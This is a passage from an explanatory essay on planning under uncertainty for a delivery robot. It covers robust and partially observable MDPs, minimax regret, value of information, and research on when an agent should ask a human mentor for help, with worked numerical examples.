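She could also give up symmetry, which the proof of the conflict relies on. Expected utility with the estimate of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 violates symmetry but satisfies the other eight axioms, if the copies of a state split its probability. Schwarz thinks agents should always give up symmetry. He imagines finding a discarded plastic bag in a park and being offered a million pounds unless it contains a red tetrahedron with certain letters on it in green ink, in which case he would owe a penny. Under maximin, he should refuse. He concludes that all rules for choosing without probabilities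 are terrible, and that even a vague probability is better than none.

Symmetry is hard to defend for the robot, because its designer knows that streets contain more litter than tortoises. But Binmore points out that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a "small world", where the agent can examine every possibility in advance. A pavement with unlisted objects on it is not a small world. And the robot could satisfy eight of Milnor's nine axioms, as it could Savage's, while using badly wrong probabilities.

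## How do the rules change when the agent plans many steps ahead?

So far the robot has met one object and chosen one act. A real delivery round may involve dozens of unknown flags, and what the robot does at one affects what it can do at the next. For example, it can't reach the second street if debris breaks a wheel on the first.

### Choices with a future

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of acts, the probability that each act leads from one state to another, and a reward for each move. A state here is the agent's whole situation at one step, such as the robot's position, the condition of its wheels and the object in front of it. The value V of a state is the most reward the agent can expect from there on under any policy, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

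V(s) = max over acts a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, r is the reward for the move, and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. When the number of steps is fixed, the agent can work backwards from the last one.

Suppose that hitting debris or an animal at normal speed ends the robot's trip, that creeping never does, and that later rewards count in full. Let W be the value of the rest of the trip. With the estimate of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, Continue is worth 26.2 + 0.96W and Creep past is worth 22.76 + W, so creeping is better when W is above 86. With three more flagged objects to come, W is about 75 and the robot should continue. With four, W is about 99 and the robot should creep past the same object, because a collision would now cut off more deliveries.

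An MDP assumes that the agent can see which state it is in, which a robot facing an unknown object can't. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives only observations and keeps a belief, a probability for each hidden state. After each act and observation o, it updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

For example, suppose the robot's route passes two unknown patches, one near and one far. One hides an animal and the other is harmless, with equal chances either way. The robot has a motion sensor that reports movement for 80% of animals and 10% of harmless objects. If it reports movement at the near patch, the chance that the animal is there rises to 0.4/0.45, or 89%. The chance that it is at the far patch falls to 11%, so the robot should creep past the far patch. If the sensor reports no movement at the near patch, the chance that the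 animal is at the far patch rises to 82%, so the robot should stop in front of the far patch.

Hidden states make planning much harder. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) studies POMDPs whose probabilities are uncertain. It proves that if the task has no time limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the agent can guarantee more than a given total reward. With a fixed number of steps, an algorithm exists but may be impractically slow.

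### The worst case at every step

The probabilities in an MDP are usually estimates. A robust MDP replaces each estimate with a set of probabilities, such as a confidence interval, and the planner looks for the policy that does best under the worst probabilities in the set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes this as a game against an adversary, often named "Nature". The Bellman equation gains a minimum:

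V(s) = max over acts a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of probabilities that Nature may choose from when the agent performs act a in state s. If Nature may choose any probabilities at all, this is maximin. With the earlier record of 100 checked flags, Nature could raise the chance of an animal to about 7% but no further. If there is at least a 95% chance that the set contains the true probabilities, there is also at least a 95% chance that the policy earns its calculated worst-case value or more.

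In this equation, Nature chooses independently for each state and act. Researchers call this assumption rectangularity, because the possible combinations of two independent quantities fill a rectangle. In a looser version, Nature still chooses independently for each state, but its choices for different acts in that state may be linked. The agent's best policy may then have to randomise.

Rectangularity can make the robot far too cautious. Suppose it has one parcel for a house between the two patches and another for a house beyond the far one, so that the payoffs for the patches add up. If it assumes the worst patch by patch, creeping scores −20 at each, or −40 in total. Refusing to set out scores 0, so it refuses. But only one patch hides an animal. Creeping over both therefore scores 24 − 20 = 4 wherever the animal is, and a robot that takes the worst case once, over the whole route, goes.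 (The Lavaland robot's designers faced the same choice between the whole route and each step.)

The robot can do better still if, after creeping past the near patch, it finds out what the patch was. If it was harmless, the animal must be at the far patch, so the robot stops with 24 points. If it was the animal, the far patch is safe, and the robot crosses it at normal speed for a total of −20 + 30 = 10. This plan guarantees at least 10 points, but the robot has to remember what happened at the near patch.

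Grand-Clément gives another example in which memory helps. The agent has two acts to choose from. One always leads to a good state worth 1 point and the other to a bad state worth nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it can't remember earlier rounds, the best it can do is toss a coin every time. An agent with a memory tosses a coin once and then repeats whichever act leads to the good state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent with a memory scores about 4.3 points and the one without scores 2.4.

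Planners still use rectangular sets because linked ones are hard to handle. Finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every such problem would also give fast methods for a large family of problems with no known fast solution. Grand-Clément presents a proof based on the problem of deciding whether a map of one-way streets has a round trip that visits every junction exactly once. With a rectangular set, finding the worst case becomes an ordinary MDP with Nature as the agent, which standard methods solve efficiently.

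### Making robust plans less timid

One remedy, from Mannor, Mebel and Xu's *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), is to let Nature depart from the agent's best estimates at most D times. If Nature fixes its departures in advance and the agent never observes them, the problem is NP-hard. If the agent sees each departure after it happens, it can plan by working backwards as in an ordinary MDP, as long as the state also records how many departures Nature has left.

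In the two-patch problem, let "harmless" be the best estimate for both patches and let D be 1. If Nature has used its departure by the time the robot reaches the far patch, that patch is safe and worth 30. Otherwise it is worth 0, because the robot stops. Creeping past the near patch is then worth 24 + 0 = 24 if Nature saves its departure and −20 + 30 = 10 if Nature uses it there. The worst case is 10, the same guarantee as before.

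Mannor and colleagues also give a formula for choosing D when departures are independent. If each of 100 flags has a 2% chance of being an animal, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than six are. A rectangular plan would allow for all 100 being animals. They tested the idea on a simulated shop that usually gets ten customers a day but occasionally gets a rush of twenty. With D close to the expected number of rushes, the shop did about as well as under the best policy for each scenario. It did worse when the policy ignored rushes or assumed one every day.

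In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) link the states by making every transition probability a mixture of a few shared underlying factors, and Nature chooses each factor separately. They prove that planners can still find the best robust policy efficiently. In two numerical examples, their policies did better than those from a standard rectangular set, both under the original estimates and in simulations with varied probabilities.

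Linking the steps makes the robot less cautious only when the link rules out the combination in which the robot is harmed on every patch. If the hidden factor were nightfall, which brought animals onto both patches, creeping over both would again have a worst case of −40.

Another remedy keeps the worst-case rule but adds a way to choose between plans that tie on it. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, observe that the wind doesn't respond to a drone's flight plan, so judging plans only by the worst wind is too conservative. They require that a policy have the best worst-case value and that no other policy dominate it across the whole set of probabilities. Maximin rates the delivery robot's two ways of creeping past as equal, but only the one with the raised axle is best-effort.

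To find such a policy, the planner first computes all the policies with the best worst-case value, then keeps those that do best under the most favourable probabilities. If several are left, it compares how fast their values rise as the probabilities move away from the worst case. The method was tested on grids where a robot might slip. In each direction, the robot could choose between a move with a fixed chance of slipping and one whose chance could be lower but not higher. PRISM, a widely used planning tool, mostly kept whichever move came first in its input file. When the worse move came first, PRISM chose the better one in only 21% to 23% of states. With the extra step, it chose the better move in every state, and the running time at most roughly doubled.

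This wouldn't help the robot at the two patches. If it assumes the worst at each patch, refusing beats creeping by 40 points, so there is no tie to break. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies that are nearly as good in the worst case, but a 40-point gap is too large for that extension to apply.

### Regret over a whole plan

As with the maze levels, a policy's regret under one model of the world is its shortfall from the best policy for that model. A robot that knows where the animal is can score at most 10 if the animal is at the near patch and 30 if it is at the far one. Refusing to set out therefore has a largest regret of 30. Creeping past the near patch and then adapting scores 10 in the first case and 24 in the second, so its largest regret is 6, and minimax regret selects it.

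This was easy because there were only two models. In general, maximum regret is harder to compute than the worst case, because each model has its own best policy to compare with the robot's. Finding the maximum means searching for a model in which the robot does badly and some other policy does well.

Early work simplified the problem by assuming that only the rewards were uncertain. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) studied a system that learns a user's rewards by asking questions and updates its policy after each answer. On randomly generated MDPs, policies chosen by minimax regret had much lower true regret than those chosen by maximin.

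Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, also allow uncertain transitions. They work with costs and divide a policy's regret into one gap for each step:

gap = cost of the act now + best expected cost afterwards − best expected cost from the current state

Within one model, a policy's regret is the sum of the expected gaps. The planner then finds the largest total possible when the model can differ from step to step. According to the paper, this gives the exact minimax regret when the uncertainties at different steps are independent.

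Adding up the largest possible regret at each step can overstate the regret of a whole plan, even when the steps are independent. For example, a robot can take a detour that costs 5 points or a free short cut. At the end of the short cut, it can wait for a gate to open, which costs 10, or cross a patch, which costs either 0 or 10. Taking the short cut and then waiting costs 10. If the patch costs 0, the best plan costs 0 and the regret is 10. If the patch costs 10, the best plan is the detour and the regret is 5. The largest regret is therefore 10. Now suppose the worst case is chosen separately at each step. Passing up the detour adds a gap of 5 if the patch costs 10, and waiting adds a gap of 10 if the patch costs 0. The total is 15, which is impossible because the patch can't have both costs. The gaps aren't independent, because each depends on the best plan for everything that follows.

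*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) proves that with rectangular sets, even checking whether a given policy's regret stays below a limit is computationally hard. So rectangularity makes worst-case planning tractable, but not planning for regret. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best single policy that can't randomise or use memory is NP-hard, even with a finite list of models. The list can be enormous, since thirty patches with two possibilities each give about a billion models.

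Rigter and colleagues' method is still useful as an approximation. It handles linked steps by making Nature keep the same model for blocks of several steps. Longer blocks rule out more of the impossible combinations but take longer to compute. They tested the method on choosing medical treatments over a week, crossing a disaster area with uncertain obstacles, and steering an underwater glider through ocean currents forecast for different hours. The method generally had lower regret than standard robust planning. In the medical task, lengthening the blocks reduced the largest regret by about a sixth, but average computing time rose from 5 to 78 seconds. On a larger set of models the planner had not used, the reduction was only about 7%.

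### Plans that the agent abandons

A plan can include instructions for every possible observation, but an agent that recalculates halfway may still reject its original instruction, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

Take the motion sensor again, now pointed at a single object that is either harmless or an animal. Before looking, the robot has nine possible plans, since it can choose one of three acts for each reading. Four of them have these average regrets:

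| Plan | Harmless | Animal | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always creep past | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| Creep past, but stop if the sensor reports movement | 8.4 | 4 | 8.4 |
| Continue, but stop if the sensor reports movement | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| Always stop | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Minimax regret picks the plan whose largest regret, 8.4, is the lowest of all nine. Under that plan, the robot stops if the sensor reports movement. Suppose the sensor does report movement, and the robot applies the rule again. Both states are still possible and the rule uses no probabilities, so the robot gets the original regrets of 20 for Creep past and 30 for Stop, and it creeps past instead. A designer should make the robot keep to the original plan here, because recalculating ignores the sensor's evidence.

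Maximin can cause the same trouble. Suppose there is an unknown object on each of two streets, and either both are animals or both are harmless. A dispatcher will toss a coin. On heads, the robot goes north and photographs the object there for a wildlife charity, which is worth 60 points if it is an animal and nothing otherwise. On tails, it goes south and must decide whether to carry a parcel past the object there. If it plans to creep past, it averages (0 + 24)/2 = 12 points if the objects are harmless and (60 − 20)/2 = 20 if they are animals. If it plans to stop, it averages 0 if they are harmless and 30 if they are animals. If it plans to continue, it could average as little as −20. Maximin therefore picks creeping, which guarantees an average of at least 12.

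The coin lands tails. Creeping now has a worst payoff of −20 and stopping has 0, so the robot stops, although the toss revealed nothing about the objects. The original plan balanced a possible loss in the south against a possible gain in the north, and that gain is now impossible. Keeping to the plan is harder to defend here than with the motion sensor, since the robot would be creeping towards a possible animal because of a photograph it can no longer take. Grand-Clément gives an abstract example with the same structure, in which the best act in a state depends on where the agent might have started.

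With a rectangular set, the robot would have planned to stop from the start, because Nature could put a harmless object in the north and an animal in the south. Grand-Clément shows that, under mild conditions, rectangular problems have a policy that is best from every starting point, and that rectangularity is in a sense the weakest assumption that ensures this. So the assumption that made the robot refuse to cross the two patches also keeps it from changing its mind. An agent that maximizes expected utility doesn't need rectangularity to stick to its plan if it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. The value of a plan is then a weighted sum of its values after each observation, so choosing a better act after one observation also improves the whole plan.

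Designers can also compute several policies in advance and let the agent choose among them as evidence comes in, as Engelen and colleagues do. In their example, a machine has an unknown slip level p between 0 and 1, and a calibration c succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². If the agent has only one policy, c = ½ gives the smallest maximum regret, which is 1/4. Three policies, with calibrations of 0, ½ and 1, reduce this to 1/16, and five evenly spaced ones reduce it to 1/64. These figures apply only if the agent picks the best of its policies for the true p, and they exclude any losses while it learns which one that is.

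Lutz and colleagues assume that the agent learns the true model just before it starts, as when rescuers survey a disaster area and then choose one of the strategies they have practised. In their tests, regret fell most when the agent went from one prepared policy to two, often to nearly zero. A delivery robot might need only two policies, one for streets full of litter and another for streets near a park.

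### Acts the agent only partly understands

The agent may also be unsure what its own acts do. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) describes a robot whose gripper may have a fault that prevents it from lifting heavy balls. The designer marks such doubts as possible preconditions (things an act may need to work) or possible effects. With K of these marks, there are 2^K complete models of how the acts might work. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the models in which it reaches the goal.

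In one example, a plan has two acts. The first achieves the goal unless it needs a condition that doesn't hold, and the second may or may not achieve the goal. The plan fails only if the first act needs the missing condition and the second doesn't achieve the goal. If each of these has a probability of one half, the plan's robustness is 0.75. If the designer thinks the first act is 90% likely to need the condition, the robustness falls to 0.55.

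Being unsure how an act works is different from knowing that it succeeds at random. If each attempt to lift a ball had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. If there is instead a 50% chance that the gripper is faulty, three attempts are no better than one, because they all succeed or all fail. A planner that treats these attempts as independent will overestimate its chance of success, whereas treating the two patches as independent made the robot too cautious.

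When the designer gives no probability for a possible precondition or effect, Nguyen and colleagues use one half. This has the same fault as equal weighting. If she splits one doubtful precondition into two, the chance that at least one is real rises from 1/2 to 3/4, although she has learned nothing about the gripper.

An agent may also be unaware that an act exists. Halpern, Rong and Saxena, in *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010), give such an agent an "explore" act that may reveal a new one. The delivery robot might discover by exploring that it can leave the pavement by a dropped kerb and go round the object. Their main result, restated in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020), is that whether the agent can learn to act optimally, and how fast, depends on D(1, t). This is the probability that the t-th exploration finds a useful act when exactly one remains undiscovered and all earlier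 explorations failed.

The agent's chance of eventually finding the act depends on how fast this probability falls with t. If the probability stays at 5%, the chance that the agent still hasn't found the act drops to about 1% after 90 attempts. If the probability is 1/(t + 1), the chance of having found nothing after t attempts is also 1/(t + 1). This is also about 1% after 90 attempts, but from there it falls much more slowly than in the first case, though the agent will still find the act eventually. If the probability is 1/(t + 1)², there is a 50% chance that the agent never finds the act, however long it explores.

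A robot that has explored many times without success therefore can't be sure that nothing is left to find. It also has no payoff for the missing act, so it can't work out whether another attempt is worth the delay without some assumption about how good undiscovered acts tend to be. (The cost of gathering information about the object itself is a separate matter.)

Discovering a new act can also change the robot's choice among its old ones. Under minimax regret, if the robot found out halfway through its round that it could fetch help, it would switch from Creep past to Stop, as it did when the designer added that act. It would stop in front of the next unknown object after creeping past all the earlier ones, even though it had learned nothing new about what such objects are.

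## When should the agent look again or ask for help?

The robot can often find out more before it acts, for example by wiping its lens, looking from another angle or sending a picture to an operator. Each of these takes time, so the designer has to weigh the delay against the possible benefit.

Decision theorists call that gain the value of information. It is the amount by which learning something would raise the agent's expected utility, before subtracting the cost of finding out. For a perfect answer about the state,

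value of information = expected payoff from the best act in each state − expected utility of the best single act

A robot that knew what the object was would continue for a harmless one, creep past debris and stop for an animal. With estimated probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 for these cases, it would average 0.96 × 30 + 0.02 × 6 + 0.02 × 0 = 28.92 points. Without knowing, its best option is to continue, which averages 26.2. Identifying the object with certainty is therefore worth 2.72 points on average. This equals the expected regret of continuing (0.02 × 36 + 0.02 × 100), because regret is the gap between the score of the chosen action and that of the best action for the actual object.

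The value is small because 96% of the time the answer would be "harmless", and the robot would do what it was going to do anyway. Information has value only if it might change what the robot does. The motion sensor reports movement for 80% of animals and 10% of harmless objects, and we assume the 10% rate also applies to debris. A report of movement raises the chance of an animal from 2% to 14%, which is above the break-even point of 6%, so the robot creeps past instead of continuing. A look with this sensor is worth about 0.78 points. A worse sensor that detects only 20% of animals, with the same 10% of false reports, would raise the chance to only about 4%. The robot would then continue whatever the sensor reported, so the look would be worth nothing.

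Wiping the lens could be worth more than either sensor. Suppose a clean lens would let the robot recognise every familiar object, but not new ones. In the earlier calculation, 495 of 544 flags came from familiar, harmless objects. The robot would continue past those and creep past the other 49, gaining about 2.0 points per flag. So most of the value of a perfect answer comes from learning whether the flag was a false alarm.

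### Calling an operator

Suppose the robot can call an operator who always identifies the object correctly, and calling subtracts 4 points from the payoff. The robot then takes the best action for that object, so the payoffs of asking are 26 for a harmless object, 2 for debris and −4 for an animal.

| Rule | Score for asking | Best of the other acts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 24.92 | 26.2 (Continue) | Continue |
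| Maximin (worst payoff) | −4 | 0 (Stop) | Stop |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 4 | 20 (Creep past) | Ask |
| Info-gap robustness at a required payoff of 10 | 0.50 | 0.29 (Creep past) | Ask |

Under expected utility, the robot doesn't ask, because asking would take 4 points off its score and the answer is worth only 2.72. It would ask if it were less sure. With the chance of debris fixed at 2%, the answer is worth more than 4 points when the chance of an animal is between about 3.3% and 85%. The robot should also ask if the stakes are higher. For example, if driving at an animal scored −1,000, the answer would be worth 6.16 points.

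Under minimax regret, the agent asks for help because asking scores 4 points less than the best act in every state. It would ask as long as doing so lost fewer than 20 points (or fewer than 13.6 if it could also choose at random), however rare animals were. If the estimate is right, asking scores 1.28 points less per flag than continuing.

The info-gap rule also favours asking when the required payoff r is above 0 and no more than about 24.5. Each unit of probability moved from "harmless" to "animal" lowers the expected payoff of asking by only 30 points, compared with 44 for Creep past and 130 for Continue. The robustness of asking is (24.92 − r)/30, the highest of the four acts in this range. If r is higher, the robot should continue, and if r is 0 or below, it should stop.

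### Caution that never learns

Under maximin, the robot should still stop without calling, because in the worst case the operator reports an animal. The robot would then stop anyway and be 4 points worse off for having called. A smaller penalty for calling wouldn't change this, since even a call with no penalty would only tie with stopping. Nor would it matter if one answer settled a thousand later encounters with the same kind of object, because in the worst case they are all animals and the robot would have stopped for them anyway.

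Stopping doesn't reveal what an object was, so a robot that stops for a thousand flagged objects has no more information about them than it did at the start. The designer chose maximin because she had no probabilities, but a robot that follows it never collects the data needed to estimate them.

Whether the robot should ask under maximin depends on the payoff for stopping in front of a harmless object. If a late parcel lowered that payoff from 0 to −5, the worst payoff would be −5 for stopping and −4 for asking, so the robot would ask. Maximin gives a reason to ask only when the answer would improve the worst payoff by more than asking reduces it.

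A designer can keep the agent cautious and add a separate rule for asking for help. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, did this in a grid world similar to Lavaland, where the robot meets terrain that its designer never scored. The robot plans cautiously, using either the worst of a sample of plausible reward functions or their average minus a penalty for disagreement among them. It also shows a person several candidate reward functions and asks which leads to the best behaviour on each map. The answers narrow down what the new terrain is worth, so the robot can stop avoiding it if it proves valuable.

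It picks the question that it expects will reduce its uncertainty most. This isn't quite the same as choosing by value of information, because an answer can reduce uncertainty without changing what the agent does, as with the worse motion sensor. Someone paying for each answer would prefer questions that might change the route.

### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) develops the theory for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. The agent starts with a list of possible models of the world, which may be infinite, and assigns each a probability. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then plans for the worst of them. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic.

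Pessimism alone would keep the agent from trying anything new, so it also has a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the mentor's value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the act. It also lets the mentor choose whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero, a case in which a maximin robot would stop.

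Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove a safety result. Take any event that has never happened, such as the robot running over an animal. The probability that the agent is never the one to cause it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model and c is the initial belief in a certain "disaster" model, divided by w. The disaster model matches the true one until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against it relative to the truth until the event occurs. If β is high enough, the disaster model therefore stays among those the agent plans for, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks another plan or asks.

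Nobody has to describe the disaster in advance, which is an advantage over adding columns to a table. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.99999. The agent's list of models must include the true one and be rich enough to include the disaster model. The mentor could still cause the disaster, and the agent avoids causing good events that have never happened unless the mentor causes them first.

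The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and the calculations are impractical for any but very simple sets of models. The agent can match the mentor's performance without copying its choices, though. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and choosing heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

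### How often must it ask?

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) look for guarantees over a finite number of rounds, T. In each round the agent sees an input, then either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Its payoff is the chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake in that round, so its chance of avoiding one in all T rounds is the product of the payoffs. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

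Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds, T, grows, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own right act, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Each wrong guess adds only a tiny risk, but the risks accumulate. With 10,000 sections and a million rounds, a wrong guess might add an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asked only a few hundred times would have to guess in most sections, and would have much less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

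Two assumptions together make success possible. One is local generalisation, which limits the harm from using an answer given for a similar input:

|payoff of the mentor's act for x − payoff at x of the mentor's act for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a constant. If the mentor would creep past one crumpled shape, creeping past a very similar shape should be nearly as safe. The other assumption is that the mentor's policy comes from a known family that is simple enough to learn in settings without catastrophes. (The negative result holds even with local generalisation, because the mentor's policy there can be arbitrarily complicated.)

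The algorithm uses an ordinary learning method that proposes an act for each input and occasionally asks the mentor for help at random. Before acting, the agent checks how far the input is from earlier ones for which the mentor chose that act. If none is close enough, it asks for help. The learning method makes mistakes rare, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be. As the number of rounds T grows, the total extra risk compared with the mentor falls to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help.

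A robot that only has to avoid disasters could succeed by stopping forever, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to earning rewards when some acts can't be undone. It gives the example of a choice between two untried acts, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The robot can't work out which is which by reasoning alone, but a mentor can tell it.

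The average shortfall of Plaut and colleagues' agent from its mentor falls to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The number of questions grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is how many numbers describe the agent's situation. Ignoring constant factors, the agent would ask in about 3% of a million steps if n is 1, about 53% if n is 10, and about 93% if n is 100. Plaut and colleagues call the bound "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They attribute this partly to having to cover the whole space of situations with questions, and suggest that starting with recorded examples could help a great deal.

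The theorem also requires the agent to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to flagging unknowns perfectly. The best detector in the test of mislabelled photographs missed about half the new objects. A robot relying on that detector would often fail to ask for help in the situations the theorem is about.

### Asking when several plans remain plausible

Practical systems often use conformal prediction, the technique from the info-gap discussion that sets a threshold from past errors. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an influential early version for robots that plan with a large language model. In one example, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter.

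The language model writes four possible next steps, the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each a probability. To check how far to trust these probabilities, the team collected 400 practice scenarios with known right answers and scored each as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. For a target of 85% in the basic version of the method, the threshold is the 341st-smallest score. If the threshold is 0.9, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.1. It acts if only one option is left and asks for help if several are. For example, if the plastic bowl gets 0.6 and the metal one 0.3, both stay on the list, so the robot asks.

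In tests with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method that added up the language model's raw probabilities had to ask in 81% to match that success rate. Without help, the robot chose correctly 62% of the time. With an older model, GPT-3.5, KnowNo still met its target in tests without the physical robot but asked for help in 86% of cases, so a robot can meet a guaranteed success rate and still depend heavily on help.

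The threshold also ignores payoffs. With probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, a threshold of 0.1 would leave only "harmless" on the delivery robot's list, so it wouldn't ask. It still wouldn't ask if driving at an animal scored −1,000, although the answer would then be worth 6.16 points. Conformal prediction controls how often the right option is missing from the list, and the designer has to account separately for how much each omission matters.

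KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the robot can carry out the plan it chooses. In the kitchen, it chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its robot generates several sequences of movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model compares the descriptions with the instruction, and conformal prediction then narrows the list of options, which includes "none of the above". If one sequence is left, the robot carries it out. If several options are left, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the correction. In ambiguous situations, this method did 30% better than earlier methods without calibration.

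Distinguishing the two kinds of help is useful because answering a short question burdens the user much less than taking over the controls. The delivery robot should also treat "Is this an animal?" and "Please drive me past this" as separate acts, each with its own burden on the user.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set the threshold for asking for help by whether the whole task succeeds. Their robot arms use models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A second network estimates how far each proposed movement is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks for help when the estimate is above the threshold. The team tries each candidate threshold on practice tasks and keeps those with few enough failures that the true failure rate is very unlikely to be above the limit. It then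 picks the one that needed the least help.

This standard is strict. If the limit is a 10% failure rate and the designer wants 95% confidence overall across ten candidate thresholds, a threshold passes only if at most two of 100 practice tasks fail. The team has to test every threshold because a higher one doesn't always mean fewer questions. A robot that asks less at the start may end up needing more help later. Across three models and four sets of simulated tasks, the method raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over a version that couldn't ask, and met the target in most settings.

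*ENCP* (2026) tested an agent that follows written directions through simulated buildings and asks a question when too many actions remain plausible. The paper shows how much each additional question can help.

| When the agent asks | Ask rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 actions remain | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 actions remain | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 action remains | 68.7% | 98.8% |

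Going from no questions to the first threshold raises success by about 0.9 percentage points for each percentage point added to the ask rate. The next step adds about 0.5, and the last only 0.2. If an operator charges per question, calling might therefore be worth the price at the middle threshold but not at the lowest.

### Asking after the mistake

An agent may also ask at the wrong moment. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the test, where the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the expert that the first could ask for help.

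The team tried five methods that had the agent ask for help when it seemed unsure what to do. All five helped, but the agent ran confidently past the coin and asked mostly once it was at the wall. A detector of unusual images did somewhat better. Asking at random moments beat all five confidence-based methods and roughly matched the better version of the detector, probably because some of the random requests came early enough to help.

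To see how much better the agent could do, the team trained two asking policies directly on the test levels. Both did far better than random asking. The policy that received the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The policy that received only the original agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and seems to have learned to ask near ledges instead. Apparently the original agent had no internal representation of the coin, since running right had always been enough, and an agent can't use its own uncertainty to decide when to ask about something it has learned to ignore.

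*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments. The agent could hand control to an expert and take it back, but had no contact with the expert during training. Each step under the expert's control carried a penalty, which ranged from zero to about the average reward per step. At the highest penalty, leaving everything to the expert earned roughly zero. No method was consistently best, and all performed well below a policy trained with access to the expert and the test levels.

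Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that asking an expert may be an alternative when training can't include the unusual situations. That may work, but these results matter because the agent still has to notice that a situation is unusual before it acts.

### Wrong and late answers

Most of this work assumes a reliable helper. *ENCP* uses a simulator that always gives the right move, and the mentor theorems guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor. Ren and colleagues say their guarantee requires people to help faithfully, and they leave human error to future work. But the effect of occasional mistakes is easy to bound. If a robot with an 85% guarantee asks for help in 67% of trials and 5% of the answers are wrong, the guarantee falls to about 82%.

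Suppose the delivery robot's operator is wrong with probability e, and each mistake leads the robot to the worst act for that object. The largest average regret of asking is then 4 + 100e, so under minimax regret the robot should ask only if e is below 16%. Under info-gap with a required payoff of 10, it should ask only if e is below about 12%.

The robot can treat the operator's answer like a sensor reading and combine it with its own estimate, rather than simply obey it. Suppose the operator recognises 95% of animals but also mistakes 5% of other objects for animals. If the operator reports an animal, the chance that the object is one is only about 28%, because so few of the flagged objects are animals. The robot should then creep past instead of stopping.

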